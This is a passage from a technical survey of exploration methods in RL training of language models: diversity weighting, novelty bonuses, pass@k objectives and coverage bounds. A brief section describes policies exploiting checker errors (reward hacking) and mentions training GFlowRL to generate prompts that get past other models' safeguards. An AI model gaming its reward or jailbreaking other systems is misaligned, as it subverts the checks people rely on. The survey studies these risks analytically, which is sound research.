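H is the next-token entropy at position t, α sets its influence, and P is a temperature. Entropy measures how uncertain the policy was, so if two responses first differ at position t, both get the same H there and the weight doesn't favour the rarer choice. Failed responses also get more weight where the policy was uncertain, which pushes it away from them harder. At P = 1 and equal entropy, a response with an advantage of 1 has about 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of −1, so the method mainly emphasises successes. In Jin and colleagues' runs, training only on successes reduced entropy the most.

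With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the weights raised GRPO's score on MATH-500 from 73.0% to 74.1% and on AIME 2024 from 20.0% to 25.0%. With the instruction-tuned version, they raised MATH-500 from 82.7% to 84.2% but lowered GPQA-Diamond from 32.8% to 32.2%. Vanlioglu warns that the method is highly sensitive to its settings. The best α was 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for the other.

### The targets for two correct responses

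The table compares how the pair would end up under each method in the ideal case, with rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

| Method | Common response | Rare response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Expected reward, plain gradient, at 99% accuracy | 0.986 | 0.004 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| FlowRL and GFlowRL, equal lengths | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| LAD, after many rounds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
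| Inverse probability scaling | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The unlikeliness reward and the entropy-guided weights have no comparable formula. Among the others, only inverse probability scaling makes the two responses equally likely, although MARA achieves the same result by changing the rewards. FlowRL, GFlowRL and LAD aim to preserve the initial model's proportions among correct responses, so they protect existing variety more than they promote rare solutions. None of these methods can reinforce a correct response before the policy samples it, and neither can objectives based on pass@k, which reward rare successes in a different way.

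### Rare responses that fool the checker

A method that amplifies rare correct responses also amplifies rare wrong responses that the checker accepts. Suppose a third response, with a starting probability of 0.0001, is wrong but passes. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, it ends at about 0.001, because its probability under the reference policy is so low. Under exact inverse probability scaling, it ends at one third, the same as each correct response. If there were 100 such wrong responses and each counted as a separate outcome in training, together they would end up with 98% of the probability.

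The unlikeliness reward carries less risk, because it changes the reward of an accepted response by at most a quarter. Ordinary GRPO also carries risk, since a single accepted response in a group of 32 has an advantage of about 5.6. FlowRL's reference policy gives limited protection, because at β = 15 a reward of 1 outweighs a reference probability 3 million times lower. Dividing by length weakens the protection further.

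He and colleagues avoided the problem by using Lean, which accepts only valid proofs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that more diversity can preserve undesirable outcomes if the reward favours them, but its language model tests also used exact checks. Liu and colleagues trained GFlowRL with a noisier reward to write prompts that get past other models' safeguards. Training remained stable, but that doesn't show whether the policy was exploiting errors in its reward. Policies can easily find such errors when a model grades the responses, as they did in Ackermann and colleagues' runs. A bonus for rarity would have reinforced those exploits most strongly when they first appeared.

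## Rewards for novelty and for success within several attempts

Novelty bonuses add reward for responses unlike those the policy has already produced, to encourage it to sample rare solutions sooner. Training for pass@k instead rewards a group of attempts if any of them succeeds.

### Counting final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training problems a model solved at least once during GRPO training, and how many the untrained model solved with the same number of responses. The model trained with GRPO was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. On problems it had not solved, it produced fewer distinct answers than the untrained model, although such problems give no reward gradient. The loss of variety must therefore have spread from the solved problems through the shared parameters.

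Final answers are easy to count. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average. For a problem x and an answer a, the bonus is

b(x, a) = min( 1, 1/√N(x, a) )

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer so far. The trainer adds c·b to the GRPO advantage, with c = 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. A new answer gets the full bonus, and one that has come up 100 times gets a tenth of it. The only extra cost is a table of counts and a check for whether two answers are equivalent. To stop the policy from exploiting the bonus, Song and colleagues exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update, so that only the reasoning before it changes.

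The plain bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that revisiting wrong answers is harmful, because the checker's verdict on an answer never changes, so one visit is enough to learn it. Their variant UCB-Con subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal for its first three appearances and a negative one after the fourth. With a constant of 1, which they used on the easier training set, the signal is never positive and only penalises repetition. Another variant, Batch, ignores history and penalises each response according to how many others in its group gave the same answer.

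The table averages the final test results over two models and two training sets, with three runs of each.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8% | 48.3% |
| Plain bonus | 30.1% | 49.4% |
| UCB-Con | 32.0% | 49.4% |
| Batch | 31.5% | 51.0% |

UCB-Con's advantage over the plain bonus is hard to explain because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. The advantage may come from lower noise, or from a rule in UCB-Con that drops the bonus when every response in a group is correct. The bonuses helped most on training problems that the untrained model failed in all 512 attempts. The model solved more of these problems with the bonuses, but training on them didn't meaningfully improve its results on the test problems.

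Counting answers can't distinguish between two ways of reaching the same answer. It also requires a task with few possible answers, which rules out most writing and many coding tasks.

### Estimating counts over reasoning states

Counting exact repeats of the text written so far would be useless, because long texts almost never repeat exactly. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how often the model has been in a similar state. Its method, MERCI, uses a coin-flipping network. Each time a state occurs, the software draws d random values of +1 or −1 and trains the network to predict them from the state. The best prediction is the average of all the draws for that state. After one visit, every entry in that prediction is +1 or −1, so the average of the squared entries is 1. After n visits, the draws partly cancel and the expected average is 1/n. Similar states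 get similar predictions, so they share a count. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) had already used this technique in RLHF, with one count for each whole response.

In MERCI, the count stands in for uncertainty about the reward. Variances add up along a response, so the trainer should sum them before taking the square root. For 400 tokens with a variance of 0.01 each, this gives 2, whereas adding up the standard deviations would give 40 and strongly favour long responses. The final formula also divides by the response length l:

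B = √( (1/l) Σ_(i∈I) ‖f(s_i)‖² / d )

Here f(s_i) is the network's prediction at token i, and d is 20. The set I contains the tokens that pass three filters, which keep the highest-scoring 30%, discard isolated tokens, and remove irrelevant material such as repetition.

The trainer standardises B within the group, sets negative values to zero, multiplies the result by a coefficient of at most 0.4 and adds it to the advantage. A cap limits the change to half the magnitude of the original advantage, so the advantage of a novel success can rise from 1 to 1.5, and that of a novel failure from −1 to −0.5. If every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the cap is also zero and MERCI adds nothing on the prompts where exploration is most needed.

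With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MERCI raised GRPO's average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks from 65.8% to 67.4%, and its average accuracy per attempt from 40.5% to 42.2%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 50% to 60%, or three more problems. On Spider, a test of database queries outside the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pass@16 of 94.6% before training, 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% with MERCI, so the bonus recovered only a small part of the loss. MERCI needs a second copy of the language model to process every response, though Zhang and colleagues describe the extra computing as minimal.

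### Novelty in hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's own internal activations and train no extra network. Their method, RepExp, averages the last-layer activations over all tokens of a response and compresses them to a list h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

b_i = h_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ h_i, with Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

where the sum runs over the responses in the group. DEPO measures the uncertainty of preference pairs in much the same way. Suppose seven of eight responses have identical lists of length 1 and the eighth is at a right angle to them. With a small λ, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1, so the score works like a count within the group.

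RepExp's bonus depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, two responses each get a bonus close to 1 even if they are nearly the same, with vectors that have a cosine similarity of 0.99. At λ = 1, those two responses get 0.34 each, compared with 0.5 each for two responses with orthogonal vectors. RepExp also keeps no memory between updates, so it can reward the same set of varied responses every time a prompt returns.

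The trainer adds a novelty bonus b, multiplied by a weight β, to each response's reward before GRPO computes advantages. In a group where every response fails, the rewards differ only in their bonuses. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it usually does, β cancels. Novelty alone then determines the advantages, and a small β doesn't make them smaller.

| Method | What it treats as new | Where the bonus enters | Effect when every response fails |
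|---|---|---|---|
| Answer counts | Answers seldom given to this problem | Added to the advantage | A small push towards rarer answers |
| MERCI | Reasoning states seldom visited in training | Added to the advantage, then capped | None |
| RepExp | Responses unlike the rest of the group | Added to the reward | Novelty sets the whole advantage |

After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts per problem with RepExp as it did in 256 with GRPO. RepExp did slightly worse than the unlikeliness reward up to 64 attempts and better beyond that. Its responses were also less likely under the original model, while GRPO's were more likely. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the RepExp bonus added about 4% to GRPO's GPU time.

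### When the differences don't matter

The policy in the earlier example, which varies its wording but always solves 17 × 24 the same way, would keep receiving a bonus for new text indefinitely. Such a bonus rewards changes in wording and adds noise to the signal about which responses are correct.

In mathematics training, MERCI's network gave high scores to Python code that the model wrote but could not run. Without the filter for such material, average pass@k fell to 63.8% and accuracy per attempt to 38.9%, both below plain GRPO, which has no bonus.

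Scores based on hidden states can mislead in the same way. Tuyls and colleagues also used their score to pick varied responses from a large pool before checking them. This helped strong models but could hurt weak ones, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text looks novel. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, RepExp raised average scores in all four combinations of model and algorithm. But its responses had less varied sentences and equations than plain GRPO's on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the setting where they measured diversity.

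### Estimating pass@k

Verma advises against estimating pass@k from exactly k responses, because each problem then contributes only a 0 or a 1 and the result is noisy. (Verma also calls this estimate biased, but it is correct on average.) The usual method draws n ≥ k responses, of which c are correct, and computes

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible subsets of k responses that contain no correct one. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) credits the formula to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, it gives 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Inserting the observed success rate of 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.68, which is too low on average because that curve bends downwards.

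### What the gradient of pass@k rewards

For one prompt with success probability p, the chain rule gives

∇[ 1 − (1 − p)^k ] = k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

The factor in front is positive, and ∇p is the gradient for ordinary accuracy. With right-or-wrong rewards, the pass@k gradient therefore points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient and differs only in size. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on this point in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*.

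Pass@k doesn't favour variety among correct responses. Once one attempt is correct, a second correct one earns nothing extra, whether it repeats the first or uses a different method. The attempts are independent draws from one policy, so one can't be chosen to cover what another misses. In the earlier example of two correct responses, exact training for pass@k lets the common one pull as far ahead of the rare one as plain gradient training does, but takes longer.

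The division of effort between prompts changes. The table shows the factor that multiplies ∇p for pass@8 and for GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes its factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) in large groups.

| Success rate | Pass@8 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.0000008 | 3.3 |

GRPO already emphasises hard prompts. Pass@8 differs mainly in that it almost stops training on prompts the model solves half the time or more.

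*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that policy entropy stayed relatively high under pass@k training and rose after step 200, but fell to a low value under pass@1 training. The paper concludes that the pass@k objective encourages exploration. A simpler explanation is that under pass@k training the policy stops becoming more certain on prompts it has nearly mastered, so it loses less variety on those prompts and less of that loss spreads to others. This is a benefit, but it doesn't require the objective to reward different solutions.

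Neglecting easy prompts can also reduce accuracy on a single attempt. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half have 1%, and that raising some parameter increases success on the easy ones at a rate of 1 and decreases it on the hard ones at a rate of 0.2. The average gradient for pass@1 is then +0.4. For pass@8, which weights the hard prompts more heavily, it is (0.0625 × 1 − 7.46 × 0.2)/2, or about −0.71, so training on pass@8 lowers the parameter and pass@1 falls. Barakat and colleagues prove that such conflicts arise when improving the heavily weighted prompts lowers average pass@1. They offer this as an explanation for why pass@k rose and pass@1 fell in earlier coding experiments.

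The gradient is also hard to estimate. One early method sets each response's advantage to the group's best reward minus the best reward among the other responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that this advantage is non-zero only when exactly one response in the group succeeds. In a group of eight, that happens at most 39% of the time, when each response has a 1/8 chance of success, and only 3% of the time when the chance is 1/2.

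### OrderGrad and the best few of k

Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, generalise this family. Their method, OrderGrad, sorts the rewards of k responses from lowest to highest and maximises a weighted sum:

J = E[ Σ_j α_j R_(j:k) ]

Here R_(j:k) is the j-th lowest reward and α_j is its weight. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the highest reward gives pass@k, which the paper calls Max@K. Top-M@K averages the M highest of the K rewards.

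The advantage of response i is the average value of J over all groups of k responses that include it, minus the average over all groups that don't. With eight responses, two of them correct, and k = 4, each correct response gets an advantage of 1 − 0.571 = 0.429 under Max@K, and each wrong one gets 0.714 − 0.857 = −0.143. The gradient is unbiased, and computing it takes little more than a sort, which takes about a millisecond for 10,000 rewards.

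In mathematics training, Top-M@K achieved a higher pass@k than Max@K, although Max@K optimises pass@k directly. Parmas and colleagues expected averaging over several top responses to make the gradient less noisy. Top-M@K also weights easy and hard prompts more evenly. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets 7.8 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate under Max@4, but only twice the weight under Top-2@4.

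With rewards of 0 and 1, the objective still depends only on p for any choice of weights, so no choice rewards a solution for being different. With graded rewards, however, max@K can favour a response that occasionally scores very high over one that reliably scores fairly well, and the direction of the gradient also changes.

### Changing what the model samples

Another approach leaves the main reward alone and makes unusual responses more common in the training data. Mesh Learning does this with descriptions of different methods. Guided-RLVR, from October 2026, intervenes during generation. At the end of a sentence, if the next token is uncertain enough, a small controller network picks one of six types of steering word, such as words of contrast or reflection. The software then raises that word's logit until its probability is 0.5. For a word with probability 0.01, it adds log 99, or about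 4.6.

Eight of the ten responses to each prompt are guided, and the policy and the controller learn from the same advantages. The policy update uses the original probabilities and doesn't correct for the guidance. In this example, the word appears about 50 times as often as the policy would have chosen it, so it has a correspondingly larger influence on the update. The policy can therefore learn quickly from rare openings, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the policy's own expected reward.

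In tests by Yang and colleagues, Guided-RLVR raised GRPO's average across ten mathematics and coding scores from 56.6% to 58.4% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 60.6% to 72.6% on Qwen3-4B. The best competing method, RepExp, reached 57.3% and 69.8%. On MATH, the 7B model also wrote more varied sentences and equations with Guided-RLVR than with GRPO. Training took 12.6% more GPU time. That figure excludes the controller's preliminary training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which the competing methods did not receive.

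Guided-RLVR also gives a small extra reward to correct guided responses whose reasoning makes the answer more predictable. On MATH, the 7B model had a pass@1 of 65.6% and a pass@16 of 80.6% with the full method. Without the extra reward, it scored 62.0% and 79.6%, almost the same as plain GRPO's 62.1% and 79.4%, so the gain doesn't come from sampling alone. Choosing the steering words at random gave 63.4% and 77.2%, which is better than GRPO for single attempts but worse for 16.

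## Whether more exploration produces better models

Raising policy entropy doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and methods that improve accuracy often reduce the number of problems the model can solve when given many attempts. Whether exploration helps therefore depends on how researchers measure it and how many attempts the model gets.

### Entropy as a measure of exploration

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 8,000 problems, optimiser and sampling settings for each. GTPO, a variant of GRPO that suppresses rises in entropy, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. MATH-500 scores still rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the 3B model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the 7B model. Plain GRPO scored only 2.8 points higher with the 3B model and 0.8 points higher with the 7B model.

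Those scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. GTPO did much worse when the model had 64 attempts. The table gives MATH-500 results for the 7B model, and its last column estimates how much of the starting model's variety of valid strategies remained. EP-GRPO adjusts each token's advantage according to the model's uncertainty.

| Method | Greedy accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategies kept |
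|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

The rankings also changed with model size and benchmark. Clip-Cov had the highest average over five benchmarks on the 3B model (27.8%), and KL-Cov had the highest on the 7B model (35.7%). Each method had only one run, and one AIME problem moves these averages by 0.67 points, so small differences between methods mean little. The 7B Clip-Cov run is the one that collapsed late in training, when the share of responses with a marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The paper gives that run's last MATH-500 score before the collapse as 60.8% in the text and 72.8% in the results table.

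Entropy predicts accuracy poorly because it combines several kinds of uncertainty. Let Y be a whole response, R the checker's verdict and p the chance of a correct response. The verdict depends only on the response, so

H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y | correct) + (1 − p) H(Y | wrong)

The entropy of correct responses includes uncertainty about which method to use and uncertainty about how to write it out. Suppose a policy is right half the time, choosing evenly between two methods with one fixed text each, and otherwise produces one of 1,000 equally likely wrong responses. Its total entropy is 4.49 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether the response is correct, 0.35 from the choice of method, and 3.45 from the choice of wrong response. If training removes every wrong response and keeps both methods equally likely, entropy falls to 0.69 nats without the loss of anything useful. Losing one of the methods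 after that removes only the remaining 0.69 nats.

Measurements fit this account. Wrong responses had a higher average token entropy than correct ones in all 12 models examined. When both kinds of response came from the same 40 to 57 questions, the difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12. The share of strategies kept also correlated strongly with pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods on the 3B model and 1.00 across five on the 7B model. This correlation is promising but not established, because it rests on few methods and a language model judged which solutions were valid.

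The same experiments seem to support the covariance formula for entropy, which Jin and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of individual steps. The formula gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7%. But this test used the measured changes in the logits, so it confirms only that logit changes determine entropy changes as the formula says. It does not test whether advantages predict the logit changes, which they did poorly in Jin and colleagues' runs.

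### When a higher temperature stops helping

If training only made the policy too certain, a higher sampling temperature should restore the lost variety. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy with 1 to 16 attempts at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the temperature helped QwQ-32B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It did little for MiMo-7B-RL and the Qwen3 Thinking models, and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

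Tan and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, but QwQ-32B went through reinforcement learning too. The newer models also have less room to improve. Qwen3-4B-Thinking already solved 99.2% of MATH-500 and 90% of AIME 2024 within 16 attempts.

The proposed remedy, Latent Exploration Decoding, uses the model's intermediate layers, whose next-token predictions are less certain than the final layer's. It keeps only the tokens that the final layer ranks highest, adds up the last few layers' predictions one layer at a time, and picks the running total with the highest entropy. Where the final layer's prediction is uncertain, the method samples from this flatter distribution instead. Across five models and six benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 0.61 points and pass@16 by 1.03. Such small gains are weak evidence that the intermediate layers contain alternative lines of reasoning. Their uncertainty may only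 mean that the model hasn't finished computing the next token.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature of a model trained with RLVR until its entropy matched that of its starting model. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9 and roughly doubled the trained model's entropy. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so the added randomness did not bring back most of the solutions that training had made rare.

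### Whether training finds new solutions

Yue and colleagues asked mainly whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with GRPO, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

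The starting model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B starting model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. By contrast, training a model on the reasoning of a stronger one (distillation) raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

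Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In their comparison of algorithms, the narrowing seems to depend on how long training lasts. All runs in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B and used the same data and no KL penalty.

| Method | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
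| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

At this stage, three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the starting model at 256 attempts on Omni-MATH, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500. Tripling GRPO's training raised its score by 3.2 points at one attempt but lowered it by 4.4 points at 256. A KL penalty of 0.001 hardly changed pass@1 and made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@128.

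NVIDIA's ProRL paper (2025) made the opposite claim, that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that its starting model never solves, no matter how many attempts it gets. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* reports gains in pass@1. These gains are useful in practice but can't settle the dispute, because making rare solutions common would also produce them.

### How large k rewards lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer without a valid solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A trained model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts. Pass@k at large k therefore favours the more random model, which is usually the starting model.

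Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The starting model also overtook the trained one in coding, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though it could explain much of it on AIME.

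The manual check was also fairly lenient. One of the two starting-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the response reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel.

### Tests from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the crossing curves. A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it can barely raise that score but can still make the model's answers less varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set and measured it on two harder benchmarks. Nearly all the gain in average accuracy came by the 5th pass. Between the 5th and the 20th,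 accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. An overall decline in pass@256 can therefore hide gains on some problems. But a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve a problem.

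In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems because every response is wrong, but this version gives each response a reward of −1, which makes that response less likely. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two hard benchmarks. Jin and colleagues found that training only on failures keeps entropy high. The improvement may therefore come from preserving variety, which makes it weaker evidence that the model learned new reasoning.

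Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) weights each problem by how much an update could still raise pass@k. With its default settings, it gives weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 to problems with zero, one, two and three successes in eight attempts, and drops problems with more successes. On AIME 2025, BBG reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the starting model and 46.7% for GRPO. On the other three benchmarks, its pass@256 was within 0.4 points of the starting model's. Its single-attempt accuracy was 0.9 to 2.5 points below GRPO's on the three benchmarks with figures for both methods. BBG thus mostly prevents losses in pass@256, and its one clear gain over the starting model amounts to three AIME problems.

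Several other studies from 2026 also find that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely:

- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the starting model solves only rarely. Training can settle on a wrong answer to such a problem before it ever samples a correct one.
- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes in the output distribution, and not to changes in how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.
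- Verma calls a small test on Qwen3-14B decisive. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those two figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may rest on a single problem.

The starting point and the choice of problems can change the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in mathematics and still saw the curves cross, though often at more than 32 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on problems in a planned order raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 49.8% to 60.4% at one attempt and from 95.4% to 96.2%, a gain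 of four problems, at 256 attempts.

### Agents and long chains of reasoning

The results are more favourable for agents, which act over several turns and receive new information from tools or an environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that trained agents continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew. This held for GRPO, PPO and GiGPO (which gives credit to individual steps). The tasks included a navigation game, multi-turn coding and command-line work.

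*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better in two attempts than its starting model in sixteen, and presents this as evidence of new abilities. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that. For example, if training only raised the success rate on every problem from 5% to 50%, the trained agent would succeed within two attempts 75% of the time, while the starting model would succeed within sixteen attempts 56% of the time.

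A model can learn to solve problems that were out of reach in practice even if training only makes it more reliable at steps it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR works this way, by countering the exponential drop in success rate as solutions get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 200-step solution about 7 times in 10 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. Training on shorter problems could raise per-step accuracy, since the model solves those often enough to learn from them.

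*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this kind of extension with artificial logic problems. The model had to decide which of four conclusions followed from a set of facts, and the researchers controlled how many steps the proof needed. Models trained on deeper proofs could solve deeper unseen ones, but even the best model's accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth.

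For problems whose rules can combine several conditions, the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as D^γ, where D is the proof depth. The exponent γ was 2.05 for GRPO, 1.70 for DAPO and 1.65 for GSPO, so doubling the depth multiplied the number of steps by 4.1, 3.2 and 3.1, respectively. The order of the problems mattered more than the algorithm. With DAPO, γ was 1.33 when depth increased gradually and 2.36 when every problem had the full depth. Starting with problems the model can already solve may therefore help exploration more than changing the algorithm.

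These experiments mostly use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what much larger models can learn. On single-turn mathematics, standard RLVR mainly shifts probability among solutions the model could already produce. The case that training adds new abilities is stronger when the model gets outside feedback or builds long solutions from steps it learned on shorter ones.

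### Why coverage sets a minimum cost

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that no exploration method can fully make up for a poor starting model. They separate two costs, which are the number of responses that someone has to grade and the number that the computer has to generate. Their coverage coefficient is

C_ref = max_y π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

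where π* is the best policy under a KL penalty and the maximum also runs over prompts. In the earlier example of optimistic exploration, the reference policy gave the best response a probability of 0.001 and π* gave it 0.973, so C_ref is 973. XPO's guarantee uses a different coefficient, which allows for the best possible distribution of responses instead of the reference policy's.

Their theorem covers policies of the form

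π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β )

where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the response and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds roughly to training only a model's last layer. With rewards between 0 and 1, an algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses graded, or generate a number of samples on the order of

min( C_ref , exp(1/(2β)) , exp(β²d/2) )

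The proof uses a problem with one good response, which the algorithm doesn't know and the reference policy rarely produces. The algorithm can sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C_ref draws, or it can search for parameters that make the response likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. An exploration bonus can reduce the amount of grading, but it can't avoid this search.

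SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, comes close to this minimum while requiring little grading. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy. It requests rewards for a pair only if the difference between the two responses' descriptions is unlike the differences already collected, using a measure similar to DEPO's uncertainty bonus. The other pairs take computing time but need no grading. The number of graded pairs cannot exceed a fixed limit, no matter how many pairs the algorithm draws.

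The algorithm then fits a reward model to the graded pairs and improves it in rounds. In each round, it draws responses from the reference policy and keeps one with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. It ignores the prediction for responses unlike anything in the collection, so an unreliable estimate can't dominate the search. It then gets rewards for the chosen response and a comparison response, and refits the reward model. The total number of grades doesn't depend on C_ref, but the number of generated samples grows in proportion to it. The finished policy also needs roughly C_ref draws, multiplied by constants and logarithmic factors, for every answer.

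Online DPO and XPO choose what to try by changing the policy's parameters and sampling from the result. Foster and colleagues prove that, for this class of policies, no such method can always be efficient in both grading and computing time. The proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The result concerns the worst case, so XPO may still work well on a particular model.

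Coverage of single tokens can replace coverage of whole responses under a strong condition. If π* makes every token at most twice as likely as the reference policy does, the token-level coefficient is at most 2. The response-level coefficient can still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, over 100 tokens. Of these two coefficients, only the token-level one affects how much computation a second algorithm by Foster and colleagues needs. The algorithm works backwards from the last token and collects partial responses that help it estimate which continuations are worthwhile.

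This requires that π* can be written as a sequence of next-token choices, each with the simple form above. A reward that is a weighted sum of token descriptions isn't enough, because the value of an early token depends on everything that may follow it. The algorithm must also be able to return to a partial response and continue it differently. An action may be longer than one token, such as a lemma in a proof. In the 200-step example, the coefficient is about 1.1 at the step level, compared with about 1.4 billion at the response level, so the potential reduction is enormous if partial solutions reveal whether they are on the right track. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept because its other requirements are high.

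### Published training settings

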